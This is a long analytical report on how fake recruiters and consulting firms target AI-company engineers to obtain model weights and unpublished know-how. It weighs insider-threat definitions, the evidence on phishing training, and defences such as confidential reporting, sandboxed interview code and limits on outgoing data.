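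The 2026 list can also describe an attack that uses both routes. In the invented case, the client's fake firm is a front operation, the first consulting calls are elicitation, and paying for a list of colleagues who approve access falls under bribes and cooperation. A coding test is social engineering. The attacker then expands his access and finds a less secure copy of the weights, which are two more entries. These six entries, from four categories, cover the whole attack.

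The reply works much less well for the MITRE catalogue, because combining its techniques can't properly describe a paid report if none of them covers the most important part. The omission follows from the catalogue's purpose, which is to record network intrusions. But a company that checked its defences against every entry could still be unprepared for an engineer who sells her knowledge over a series of calls.

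Even if a catalogue has an entry for every step of an attack, the steps still have to be judged together, because one can make the next much more likely to work. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of engineers would run a file from a stranger, but 30% would run one from a client who had paid them for three calls. If 10% of engineers get as far as the third call, the slower approach infects 3% of all the engineers targeted. That is one and a half times as many as sending the file at once, and the attacker also learns something from every call. A company that rated the file and the calls separately would miss much of the danger.

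Someone at the company also has to connect the entries, which different people usually handle. The security team looks for malicious files, a manager may hear about outside consulting, and the purchasing department checks suppliers. In the invented case, the security team might see an unfamiliar coding project on the engineer's laptop while her manager knows only that she has a new client. Neither fact is alarming alone, and the purchasing department has nothing to check because the client never contacted the company.

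## Is an engineer who answers a fake recruiter an insider?

The engineer in the invented case was an insider, by the British government's definition, long before a recruiter wrote to her. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises organisations on protecting their people and premises, defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. Being an insider doesn't mean she has done anything wrong. NPSA uses a separate term, "insider event", for something an insider does that harms or could harm the organisation, whether intentionally or not.

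The engineer's dealings with the recruiter are harder to classify. They could be an insider event, a network intrusion or both, and the company's answer affects who investigates, what they look for and how they treat her.

### What the definitions require

Until May 2023, NPSA used a much narrower definition of an insider: someone who exploited, or intended to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. An engineer who unknowingly ran a malicious coding test wasn't an insider in that sense, because she didn't exploit her access. NPSA changed the definition partly because its research showed that people with legitimate access can do harm unintentionally. Its literature review also found that most definitions depended on access, not malice. NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, a set of training modules, now gives being tricked as an example of an unintentional event.

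The best-known American definitions come from CERT, a cybersecurity programme at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *Decoding Insider Threat*, from the security training organisation SANS, CERT defines a malicious insider as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who intentionally exceeds or misuses authorised access and so harms the organisation's information or systems. Both CERT and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also count unintentional harm by insiders as an insider threat.

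BaMaung, McIlhatton and colleagues (2016), in *The Enemy Within*, found no commonly agreed definition of insider threat among academics or governments. Most of the definitions they compared involved trust and access, and many also mentioned knowledge of the organisation. Several academic definitions required intent, but the US National Insider Threat Task Force included people who misuse their access "wittingly or unwittingly".

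The definitions also differ on people who know something valuable but have no login. Suppose an AI company tells a university researcher about an unpublished training method so they can write a paper together. She is an insider under NPSA's definition because the company told her about the method, but she is an insider under CERT's only if hearing about it counts as access to the company's data.

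SANS objects that official definitions are too broad, because most people think of an insider threat as a trusted person who does harm on purpose. The objection has some force, since a company that reports 40 "insider incidents" in a year could be counting 40 employees who clicked on malicious links, or 39 such employees and one spy.

### The unintentional insider

CERT's category of the unintentional insider fits the malware route closely. *Analysis of Unintentional Insider Threats Deriving from Social Engineering Exploits* (Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, 2014), written mostly by Carnegie Mellon researchers, defines such an insider as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has or had authorised access to the organisation's network, system or data. The person acts, or fails to act, without malicious intent, and so unwittingly causes harm or substantially raises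 the probability of serious harm later.

An engineer who runs a fake coding test on her work laptop meets all four conditions, even if the company removes the malware before it steals anything, because running it made a theft much more likely. She may also have broken a company rule against running strangers' code, but that wouldn't make her malicious. Greitzer and colleagues give the example of a guard who doesn't check every badge and lets in someone who sets fire to the building. The guard knew he was breaking a rule but meant no harm.

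Greitzer and colleagues treat deception by an outsider as a distinct kind of unintentional threat, since an employee can also leak secrets unprompted, for example by posting them in a public database. They also distinguish attacks that deceive people once from multiple-stage attacks, which use what one person revealed to deceive another. A fake recruiter who gets one engineer to name the colleague who approves access, then writes to that colleague, is running a multiple-stage attack.

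Other organisations classify deceived employees in much the same way. The CERT Insider Threat Team's *Unintentional Insider Threats* analysed publicly reported phishing cases that involved malware. *Categories of Insider Threats*, from INSA, an American association of intelligence professionals, lists phishing scams alongside accidental disclosures and lost records.

An engineer who writes a paid report is harder to classify. She is an unintentional insider while she believes that her client is genuine and her advice harmless. If she carries on after she understands what the client wants, she is no longer acting unwittingly, but she may bear her employer no ill will and simply want the money. CERT's definition of a malicious insider covers her if she intentionally misuses her access, whatever her feelings about the company. But if she writes from memory, she doesn't use her access to produce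 the report. A company could reasonably argue that she is misusing what she learned through her access, though this stretches the definition.

In *Insider misuse of IT systems* (2013), CPNI, the British government agency that became NPSA, recognised that insiders and intruders can overlap. It called one category of cases "insider-facilitated" network exploitation. In some, employees carried malware into work on USB sticks and installed it, mostly where phishing was too difficult or where attackers had cultivated someone with access. More often, an employee opened a malicious email attachment. CPNI thought most of these people had acted inadvertently, but that some might have been working for an outsider.

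Investigators may struggle to tell a deceived engineer from a bribed one, because both may leave the same record of a file opening on a laptop. A bribed engineer could ask the recruiter for a coding test so that she can later claim he fooled her.

### Catalogues of insider behaviour

Two public catalogues describe attacks from the insider's side. The Insider Threat Matrix sorts an insider's conduct into motive, means, preparation, infringement and attempts to hide evidence. MITRE's insider knowledge base collects techniques from real cases, mainly things insiders did on their employers' computers. Both centre on the employee, so a recruiter's advertisement or first message fits neither well. An investigator could record the money as a motive and the copied files as an infringement, but the weeks of friendly interviews in between have no obvious place.

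MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, a study of why employees do or don't report suspicious approaches, takes a broader view. The study used three messages modelled on real ones from foreign adversaries, each more forward than the last. It called them "insider threat incidents", and employees reported no more than 39% of them. On this view, an insider incident can begin when a recruiter writes to an engineer, before she has done anything. The label makes sense as a way to get the message to people who can warn her colleagues, but less sense as a description of the engineer, who may have deleted the message.

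### How often do outsiders recruit insiders?

CPNI (2021) distinguished people who join an organisation in order to harm it, employees whom a third party recruits or coerces, and employees who act on their own initiative. Figures for the size of these groups in Britain usually come from the government's Insider Data Collection Study, which is now 13 years old. NPSA still quotes its findings that insiders acted on their own initiative in 76% of cases, after seeing an opportunity to exploit access they already had, and infiltrated the organisation in 6%.

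NPSA doesn't give a share for people recruited by outsiders. The remaining 18% could include cases with an unclear origin, so we can't assign all of it to them. The study also used the old definition of an insider, so its cases were people who exploited their access or meant to. It doesn't measure how often outsiders trick employees, which is the usual outcome of a fake coding test. Since the study came out before remote hiring became common, the 6% may be too low for a company that now hires engineers it has never met.

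A somewhat newer American figure comes from the Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), which draws on CERT's collection of insider cases. Its figures apparently cover around 1,100 people. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of them, or 14.0%, and 238 had colluded with at least one outsider. At least 81 of the colluders had therefore not been recruited or induced by an outsider, and some may have looked for a partner themselves.

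CPNI describes the case of Daniel Houghton, who worked for the British intelligence service MI6. He downloaded more than 7,000 top-secret files and tried to sell them to the Dutch security services, who reported him.

However, the American figure is a poor guide to spies. The cases are classed as fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property or misuse, with no separate category for espionage. Most came from federal criminal courts, and the Software Engineering Institute left out those that were dismissed or settled. If a company quietly fired an engineer for selling reports, the case wouldn't appear. Like the British study, the collection covers only people who acted maliciously.

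Both figures are also old, and recruiters' methods have changed since. The Record reports that Chinese recruiters are moving from contacting people directly to placing job advertisements and waiting for replies. A researcher who records who made the first contact could count an applicant as acting on her own initiative, even though the recruiter designed the advertisement to attract her. NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security* argues that recruiting insiders becomes more attractive as organisations improve their physical and computer security. This is a plausible reason to expect more recruitment at AI companies, which have been tightening both, but it is not a measurement of it.

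### Five people with different kinds of access

The definitions put very different people in one category. It helps to separate the cases by who uses the access, because that affects what the company can see and what it should do.

| Case | Who uses the access | Does the person know? | Records that could show it | Who would respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paid source who knows what the client wants | The engineer | Yes | Unusual searches or copying, if she takes documents | The insider-risk team, with lawyers and human resources |
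| A report writer who thinks the client is genuine | Nobody, if she writes from memory | No | Messages and payments in her own accounts, which the company can't see | Probably nobody until she or a colleague speaks up |
| An engineer who runs a coding test on her work laptop | The attacker | No | New programs, unfamiliar connections, odd use of her account | The security operations team, which handles intrusions |
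| An engineer who runs it on her personal computer | The attacker, if it holds work credentials | No | Nothing at work until someone uses those credentials | The security operations team, with her help |
| A false candidate who gets hired | The false candidate, perhaps with helpers | Yes | Identity papers, payroll details, delivery address, login locations | Human resources and both security teams |

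When an outsider is using an engineer's account, the company can end her sessions, replace her credentials and rebuild her laptop. These steps don't stop an engineer who is a paid source, because she can carry on with the rebuilt laptop and new credentials. In that case, the company has to limit her access while it investigates, and it needs lawyers and human resources staff because it may be about to accuse an employee of a crime.

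A paid source may be hard to spot even with good records. CPNI notes that Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, passed documents to Russia for years before anyone caught him. His legitimate privileges let him extract files from sensitive databases. CPNI found that monitoring was often good enough to identify the culprit after an insider crime, but not to reveal suspicious behaviour beforehand.

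If the infected computer is the engineer's own, her employer may have no right to examine it. The employer would then depend on her to hand it over voluntarily and explain why she was taking a coding test for another company. Engineers will probably be less willing to come forward if their employer treats that explanation with suspicion.

### Candidates who aren't who they claim to be

A false candidate reverses the fake job offer by deceiving the company during hiring. North Korean IT workers are the best-known examples, and RAND lists a related attack as "candidate placement".

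It is debatable whether a worker hired under a fake identity has authorised access, since the company issued his laptop and password to a person who doesn't exist. In practice he should count as an insider, because his logins are valid, colleagues answer his questions, and he can read the code his job involves without using malware. If he wants only the salary, he might do competent work for months, leaving his manager little to notice.

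False candidates and fake recruiters can also help each other, and some of the hackers behind Contagious Interview act as both. A fake recruiter collects real developers' CVs and code samples and learns how they talk about their work, which would help someone create a convincing false candidate. An AI company might therefore receive a job application from the same people who are sending coding tests to its engineers, but its recruitment staff would see only the application and its security staff only the tests.

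The company's response to a false candidate also differs from its response in the other cases. He was deceiving the company from the start, so it doesn't need to ask what changed his loyalties or whether stress led him to do wrong. Checking his identity before he gets a laptop is far more useful than watching for a change in his behaviour afterwards.

### Intrusion, insider threat or both?

People who call the fake recruiter approach an intrusion can point out that the only person with hostile intent is an outsider. In the malware route, he also carries out every important step after the engineer opens the file. He takes the session cookies, searches the code and looks for a way to reach the weights, while she may be asleep. If her employer treats the case as an intrusion, it goes to people who can remove him, and she is spared an investigation into her loyalty. An engineer who expects help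 is also more likely to admit that she ran the file.

But the description doesn't fit a paid report, which involves no intrusion. It also understates what the engineer contributes. BaMaung and colleagues explain that an outsider who recruits an employee doesn't need to locate or understand the secrets, because the employee can do both for him. This is especially useful to someone who wants an AI company's know-how. Stolen code may show what a training method does, but an engineer can explain why her team chose it and which alternatives failed.

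Wall (2013) writes in *Enemies within* that the prevailing model of data loss focused on criminal outsiders and mostly regarded insiders as "outsiders by proxy". That phrase fits an engineer whose laptop someone else controls, but not one who decides for herself what to put in each report.

The case for calling this an insider threat starts with the engineer's access. A fake recruiter chooses her because her employer trusts her with something he wants. A company that gives fewer people access to the weights therefore reduces the damage whether the recruiter bribes an engineer, fools her or takes over her laptop. In Nevo's illustrative calculation, cutting the number of people with access from 50 to ten would lower the chance of a leak from nearly two-thirds to about 18%, whether the person responsible was bribed or deceived.

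Insider programmes, however, often look for signs that a deceived engineer won't show. According to NPSA's training, a deliberate insider event requires capability, opportunity and motivation, and people on the way to one are often under stress and behave in ways that worry colleagues. An engineer who runs a fake recruiter's coding test has the capability and the opportunity but no motive to harm anyone, and she may be cheerful, well paid and fond of her employer. A programme that relies on spotting troubled employees will miss her. If it is extended to include her without changing its methods, it may treat an honest mistake as a sign of disloyalty.

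A hybrid description avoids both problems by letting the category change as events unfold. An engineer deceived by an outsider might begin as an unintentional insider and become a deliberate one if she works out what the client wants and keeps selling. Or the recruiter might send her a malicious file after the third consulting call, which would make the case an intrusion as well. This description is the most accurate, and NPSA's definitions allow for it because they cover both intentional and unintentional insider events.

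A company cannot observe when an engineer changes from a target into an insider. The change may depend on when she realised the recruiter was fake, and she has good reason to give a later date. A company that transfers the case between teams whenever its view of her changes also risks losing time and evidence.

A company can avoid much of this problem by first asking who is using the access, since its records are more likely to show that than what she knew. If an outsider is in her account, the security operations team should remove him immediately, whether or not she let him in on purpose. Someone can investigate her part at the same time. SANS's *What is Your Definition of Insider Threat* argues that an organisation's definition of the problem drives its choice of solution. In a fake recruiter case, a definition that forces a choice between the two teams is likely to leave one of them out.

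### What the answer changes for model weights

The label matters most at SL2. RAND designed this level to stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers and left insiders out of its threat model. SL2 should usually stop a low-budget version of the coding test if the test counts as an intrusion, but the same attack is outside SL2's scope if the engineer who runs it counts as an unintentional insider.

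RAND probably had deliberate insiders in mind. Its examples of SL3 attackers include disgruntled employees, and it lists social engineering separately from bribery and extortion. An SL2 company would therefore be wrong to dismiss fake coding tests as an insider problem that can wait until SL3. SL2 measures include regular security training, monitoring software and drills to find employees who ignore the rules. But SL2's email security tools don't cover LinkedIn messages, and SL2 still isn't meant to stop an engineer who knowingly sells access.

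Whether the engineer counts as an insider matters much less at SL3, where RAND added insiders to the threat model. RAND says that the measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as employees or take over their devices. Among these measures, it emphasises giving fewer people access to the weights, using interfaces that make copying difficult, and having more than one layer of defence so that a single failure doesn't expose everything. SL3 also adds an insider-threat programme, a way for staff to report security risks, and tests in which a hired team acts as an insider.

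The separate levels for know-how also add an insider-threat programme only at level 3, which a company with well-protected weights may not have reached. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that technical controls alone can't deal with employees who inadvertently share sensitive information in conversation. Those controls alone can't deal with an engineer who writes a paid report either, whether or not the company calls that engineer an insider.

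Even full SL3 protection may not be enough if a state is behind the recruiter. Stopping most standard operations by leading state-backed groups requires SL4, and RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 such operations a year. SL3 might still stop a low-budget one, so knowing that the recruiter works for a state isn't enough to tell whether SL3 would suffice.

The answer depends on how much help the engineer gets. Acting alone, she might find that she can use the weights only through an interface that blocks copying, and give up. An intelligence service could tell her about a previously unknown flaw in that interface and have a specialist guide her through exploiting it. The company would then face an insider and a skilled intruder at once. SL4 adds defences for that situation, such as dedicated hardware for every external connection to the weights. Neither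 her permissions nor the service's software should be able to override that hardware.

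## Which defences work, and how well?

A fake recruiter can fail at many points. The job site may remove his account, the engineer may ignore or report him, and her employer's systems may keep him from copying anything. Researchers have tested some of these defences on thousands of people, but the evidence for others is a few cases and a plausible argument.

### Think Before You Link

MI5's Think Before You Link campaign addresses connection requests from strangers. It teaches people to recognise a fake profile, realise the threat, report the profile and remove the contact. CPNI launched the campaign across the British civil service in April 2021, but a launch message in the Security Institute's *SyI Quarterly 7* called it "a new phase", so an earlier version must have existed.

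Employers can run the campaign themselves with posters, wallet cards and staff briefings. NPSA's guide for senior managers, *Think before you link*, suggests up to six weeks of preparation, 12 weeks of campaigning and four weeks of follow-up. It recommends that employers take measurements beforehand, then count the reports staff made and hold surveys or focus groups.

The published figures measure the campaign's reach, not whether it led anyone to reject an approach from a spy. CPNI's *Think Before You Link* (2021) reports that the campaign reached more than 450,000 civil servants and that a short run of LinkedIn adverts drew over 85,000 views. Visits to the campaign's website rose by 3,630% in a month.

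The profile-checking app that followed in May 2022 also offers lessons, awards trophies for finishing them, and lets users report suspicious profiles for NPSA to investigate, according to its developer, 3 Sided Cube. AppGoblin's *Think Before You Link* lists about 38,200 installations on Android phones, or roughly one for every 335 professionals in Britain. This figure excludes iPhones but includes people who opened the app only once.

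Neither CPNI nor NPSA appears to have published an evaluation of whether the campaign changed people's behaviour. MI5's count of approaches can't show whether it did, since the count also rises when reporting improves. The University of Portsmouth (2025) concluded from its survey that relying on professionals to police themselves "isn't working well", since one in four was unprepared. But the survey didn't compare people who had seen the campaign with people who hadn't, and the share might have been one in three without the campaign. A better test would be to launch the campaign in half of an organisation's offices, send harmless connection requests to staff in all of them, and compare how many people in each half accepted or reported the requests.

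The four steps also assume that the stranger writes first, whereas many of the recruits in the Five Eyes bulletin answered an advertisement. NPSA has since published separate guidance, Applicant Beware, which covers suspicious adverts and the behaviour of fake recruiters (Neighbourhood Alert, 2026). The day after the bulletin, Britain's security minister, Jarvis (2026), encouraged everyone to read the guidance.

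### What phishing training achieves

Many companies train staff to resist deception by sending them fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining the mistake. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups, and each employee received one test email a month for eight months. Four groups saw different kinds of training after a click, and the fifth saw only an error message.

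Trained employees clicked on phishing links 1.7 percentage points less often on average than untrained ones. The choice of email made a much bigger difference than training: 30.8% of recipients fell for a notice about vacation policy, but only 1.8% fell for one about an Outlook password. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Those who had recently taken the compulsory yearly security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

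A reduction of 1.7 percentage points does very little against an attacker who needs only one success. Suppose a fake recruiter sends a file to 50 engineers, each of whom independently has a 10% chance of opening it. The chance that at least one opens it is 99.5%. If training lowers each engineer's chance to 8.3%, that figure only falls to 98.7%.

The effect was small partly because people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson had about 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email, but they had chosen to complete it and may already have been more careful.

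To find out which part of phishing training works, Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three test emails to 4,554 employees of one company over six weeks (*Content, Nudges and Incentives*, 2024). A simple warning about the consequences of failing worked at least as well as the training material, so the benefit probably comes from the reminder that phishing exists. Requiring the most susceptible employees to complete the training didn't significantly help, and neither did rewarding people for reporting test emails. An earlier study of 14,000 employees by Lain and other researchers, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), found that those who received training did worse than those who didn't.

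*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging recent result, from a study of more than 1,300 employees at 20 European companies with the same owner. Anyone who fell for a test email had to take a short course before returning to normal work, and the rate of successful attacks halved within six months. However, everyone was in the training programme, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The first test was in January, and six months later many staff were on the companies' compulsory summer holiday, when the researchers expected fewer responses anyway. Failure rates also ranged from 0% to 36% depending on the email, which makes it hard to separate better judgement from easier tests.

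### From one click to weeks of conversation

These studies measured how people responded to a single email, usually in the middle of a working day, whereas a fake recruiter may talk to an engineer for three weeks before sending a file. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ even between clicking on a link and downloading and running an attachment, and they didn't study paid reports.

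Tóth and colleagues included a fake job invitation from Google among their test emails, and 4.6% of recipients fell for it. If the test groups were equal in size, about 170 people received the invitation and eight were fooled. That is too few to conclude much about job offers, and an unexpected invitation at a work address is far less convincing than a recruiter who has read the engineer's profile and answered her questions.

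People may also fall for fake recruiters for different reasons than they fall for phishing. Lain and colleagues concluded that people fall for phishing because they aren't paying attention, rather than because they don't know the warning signs. A job candidate pays attention and has days to think, but she may not know that installing a project can start malware, or that a detail she considers ordinary is one of her employer's secrets. Teaching her those facts could therefore help more than the phishing studies suggest, though those studies didn't test this.

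A monthly reminder would reach an engineer at least once during any conversation with a fake recruiter that lasts longer than a month, whereas an employee may click on a phishing email within a minute of receiving it. But the engineer might not apply the reminder to her recruiter, because most warnings are about strangers and by then he may seem like someone she knows.

An employer could test this by sending its engineers messages from a pretend recruiter, but the test would also reveal which of them wanted to leave. Outside researchers could run the test and give the employer only totals. Even then, some engineers would reasonably resent a job offer that turned out to be a test.

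### Reporting a recruiter without revealing a job search

If one engineer reports a fake recruiter, her employer can warn everyone else the recruiter has contacted. This makes reporting valuable even when most people don't do it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 test phishing campaigns that an American university ran between 2016 and 2020. The university's 19,341 employees reported only 5.6% of the emails and clicked on 12.5%.

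If engineers reported a fake recruiter at the same rate as the university's staff, and he wrote to 20 of them, the chance of at least one report would be about 69%. At half that rate, it would be 43%. The true rate may well be lower, because the university's staff were reporting emails to their work accounts, whereas an engineer who has replied to a recruiter on LinkedIn may have to explain why she was looking for another job. Engineers who talk to him for longer have more to explain, so they may be less willing to report him even though they have more useful information.

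A confidential channel could remove part of that problem. The engineer would report to someone on the security team who promised not to tell her manager about the job search. That person needs the recruiter's name and profile, the files he sent and whatever the engineer told him, but doesn't need to know whether she was unhappy at work. The team could then warn other engineers about the profile without mentioning her.

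The promise needs limits. If she ran the recruiter's project on a work laptop, the security team must examine the laptop and replace her passwords, and colleagues may notice. The company also can't promise to ignore deliberate theft. Mallory approached the CIA about his Chinese contact but still hid the documents he had sent. A company could reasonably promise in writing, before anyone needs it, not to punish anyone for a job search or an honest mistake.

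British engineers can also report a suspicious profile outside their company. City Security Magazine's *Think before you link* lists the networking site and CPNI as places to report one, along with a security manager. An outside report keeps an engineer's job search private, but the site or agency may not tell her employer, so her colleagues could keep talking to the same recruiter.

None of these phishing studies compared a confidential reporting channel with an ordinary one, so the argument for confidentiality is simply that engineers may stay silent if a report would show their employer they were considering another job. There is better evidence about what to tell people. Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking on one test email raised an employee's chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, partly because nothing bad had happened. That effect largely disappeared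 when the page shown after the click urged employees to report such emails. An AI company could likewise give engineers a specific instruction, such as to report anyone who asks them to run code or describe unpublished work, instead of a general warning to be careful.

More reports also mean more work for security staff, who, as Ho and colleagues note, have to deal with false alarms as well as real attacks. Most strangers on LinkedIn aren't spies, so asking engineers to report particular requests rather than every unknown contact would keep the number of reports manageable.

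### Protecting the laptop and the weights

Some defences still work after the engineer has believed the recruiter. Each stops only part of an attack.

| Measure | Who has to act | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running interview code on a temporary machine | The engineer | Malware that searches her own computer for passwords and files | Paid reports, and any account she logs in to on that machine |
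| Keeping job tests off work devices | The engineer and her employer | Direct access to her work sessions and code | Work passwords saved on her personal laptop |
| Phishing-resistant login | The employer | Passwords typed into a fake login page | Sessions stolen after a genuine login |
| Two-person approval | The employer | One engineer, or one stolen account, acting alone | An attacker who controls both accounts or changes the request |
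| Limits on outgoing data | The employer | Fast copying of the weights | Know-how, and copies of the weights stored elsewhere |

The first measure is the only one an engineer can take without her employer's help. She can rent a server for an hour, as Imankulov did, or use a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. Either should have no saved passwords, shared folders or connection to her employer's network, and she should delete it afterwards. If she signs in to her usual code-hosting account to download the project, malware can steal that login. Copying the finished project back to her laptop is also risky, because malware like Mirage Kitten's can hide in it.

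A candidate may have no time to set up a temporary machine during a live interview, so she would need to prepare it beforehand. An AI company could offer its engineers temporary machines for running any code they don't trust, without asking where the code came from. That would protect the company without forcing anyone to admit to a job search. Honest employers could let candidates take tests in a web browser, with the code running on the employer's own servers. If that became normal, a recruiter who insisted that a candidate run a project on her own computer would look more suspicious.

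A rule against taking job tests on work devices is hard to enforce. Some engineers own only one good computer, and others will run the test at work because their personal laptop lacks the right software. When engineers do follow the rule, any malware in the test runs on a device that the employer can't examine. The rule works much better if the employer also stops browsers from copying work passwords to personal devices and accepts logins only from computers it manages.

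Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations may benefit more from technical measures than from training, and recommend hardware login and password managers. A hardware security key responds only to the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything reusable. A password manager similarly fills in a password only at the right web address. Neither protects session cookies like those the DMM Bitcoin hackers used. A company can end sessions sooner or tie them to one device, but malware on that device may still be able to use them.

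The LiteLLM and DMM Bitcoin attacks show how two-person approval can fail. The second person should see, on a separate device, exactly what the approval will do, and shouldn't be someone who approves dozens of similar requests a day without reading them.

Model weights are so large that limits on outgoing data work against both a hacker and an engineer willing to leak them. These limits don't stop anyone from sending a two-page report, so the strongest technical defences for weights give almost no protection to know-how. Protecting know-how depends mainly on the engineer recognising what she is being asked for.

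No one has tested these measures against fake recruiters in trials comparable to those of phishing training. The evidence for these defences comes from how the attacks worked. Investigators can identify the step that a control would have stopped, but they can't tell whether the hackers would have found another way in.

### Checking recruiters and companies

Job sites can act against fake recruiters before an engineer sees the offer. In 2021, LinkedIn said it removed fake accounts using its own findings and information from government agencies, according to ITPro's *MI5 warns of foreign agents using LinkedIn to steal information*. In 2022, it began checking work email addresses and phone numbers, which Trend Micro's *A Growing Goldmine* describes as part of LinkedIn's effort against fake profiles.

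A work email check makes it harder for a stranger to claim to work for a well-known company. But whoever owns a cover company's domain can create as many work addresses as they like, and the check doesn't help with hijacked accounts.

The site may also have very little time to act. LinkedIn found that scammers tried to move the conversation to a personal messaging app in nine in ten reported scam attempts, and that more than half of those who tried did so in their first message, according to Human Resources Director's *Fake LinkedIn recruiters are borrowing your brand and scaring off real candidates* (2026). A site could warn users when a new contact asks for their phone number. Honest recruiters ask for it too, so the warning would often be a false alarm, and a patient spy could avoid it by waiting a week before asking.

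FDD recommended in 2025 that LinkedIn check the legitimacy of anyone who creates a company page. If checking every business was too much, LinkedIn could at least check firms that want to hire former officials or people with security clearances. The equivalent for AI engineers would be to check firms that advertise for experience with model-serving systems or unpublished training methods.

FDD's investigation found that RiverMerge was a registered company in Colorado, so a site that asked only for proof of registration would have approved it. A stronger check would identify the company's owners and confirm that its office and clients exist. That would take longer, and a recruiter who failed it could move to a site with looser rules. FDD found advertisements from the same network on smaller job sites and Craigslist.

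There is some evidence that coordinated action can reduce ordinary job scams. Human Resources Director reports that, between September 2024 and March 2025, an Australian taskforce of government, police, academics and companies advised more than 40 health organisations whose names scammers were using in fake job adverts. By the end, reports of such impersonation had almost disappeared. But the scammers may have switched to other industries, and scammers seeking applicants' money would probably give up sooner than an intelligence service looking for a particular secret.

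In November 2025, the UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK* said that ministers would work with professional networking sites to make them harder for spies to use. In June 2026, Jarvis told Parliament that the wider plan was continuing, but gave no figures on whether the sites had become harder for spies to use.

### Decoy profiles

FDD also proposed that the US government create fake profiles of former officials to attract fake recruiters. Investigators would answer the messages, learn how the recruiters work, and trace their websites and payments. The government would have to tell the job sites first, or the sites might delete the decoys as fake accounts.

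Caleb Lisenbee, an Air Force officer, made the related suggestion of letting people approached by foreign spies keep the spies' money in return for giving them false information. This would make real reports harder to trust and could waste a spy's budget, but it would require amateurs to deceive professional intelligence officers at considerable risk to themselves.

An AI company could create a decoy, such as an invented engineer who claims to manage the servers that run its models. If someone sent her a coding test, the security team could open it safely, find the server it contacted, and block that address for all staff, since the same test might already be on its way to real employees.

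A convincing decoy needs papers, conference talks and old colleagues as well as a job title, because an attacker who checks for them may notice that they are missing. The decoy would also attract many honest recruiters and waste their time. FDD reports no results from such a programme, and any government that runs one has good reason to keep it quiet. The closest public example involves a real person, the House committee staff member who kept talking to a fake recruiter with his supervisors' permission.

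### After the domain seizures

FDD reported four suspicious consulting sites in July 2026, less than a month after US authorities seized 13 domains. It concluded that Beijing was "likely continuing the tactic unabated", although it had not firmly linked the sites to Chinese intelligence.

The four sites don't show that the seizures failed. Their owners registered them in March, May and June, so at least two existed before the seizures and can't have been replacements. The June registration could have come before or after. To know whether the seizures reduced recruitment, we would need to compare the number of active sites, or preferably the number of people writing reports, before and after 10 June.

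Seizing a site stops new applicants from finding it and forces its owner to build another site and invent another firm. It does less to protect applicants who have already moved to Telegram, because the recruiter can continue those conversations without a website. Building a replacement is also getting easier. All four newly found sites used Lovable, an AI service that creates websites.

Finding the sites sooner may matter more than seizing them. The operators of the 13 seized domains had been creating sites since November 2023, so the oldest could have been running for two and a half years. FDD identified the four newer sites within just over four months of the first registration. The two groups are too small, and the investigations too different, to show a trend. But the case does show that investigators can learn a lot from a single public question, like the one that started FDD's search.

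### What the defences cost

Candidates' caution may do the most harm to honest employers. In a LinkedIn survey of 500 working Australians in May 2026, reported by Human Resources Director, 65% said they had decided against applying for a job that interested them because they weren't sure it was real. Some of those jobs probably were fake, but the survey didn't establish how many. A well-known AI company can survive this caution more easily than a new one with a plain website, no press coverage and an unfamiliar name, because cover companies look the same.

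Stricter identity checks would help some of those young companies prove they are genuine. But founders and recruiters would have to give the job site more personal documents, which thieves could steal. Some honest recruiters also have a good reason to hide their client's name, such as when a company plans to replace a manager who doesn't know it yet. The site could check the client's identity without showing it to applicants, but users would then have to trust the site's judgement.

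Privacy and security conflict more directly inside an AI company. An employer that reads its engineers' messages might catch a fake recruiter, but it would also learn about their health, job searches and complaints about their managers. The employer also wants to keep its staff, and warnings about fake recruiters can discourage them from talking to real competitors. Engineers who suspect that motive may ignore the warnings. This is another reason to keep reports of suspicious recruiters away from line managers, and to let engineers check a recruiter's identity without giving their own names.

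Limits on what engineers may discuss hamper research. AI researchers get ideas from conferences, shared code and conversations with people at other companies, and a company that forbids most of this may lose more than a spy would have taken. A narrower rule could allow talks and informal conversations but require engineers to clear any paid consulting with the security team. The team would then learn of a client who pays $800 for two pages on training data, provided the engineer reports the work, but not of a stranger at a conference who asks for the same information without offering payment.
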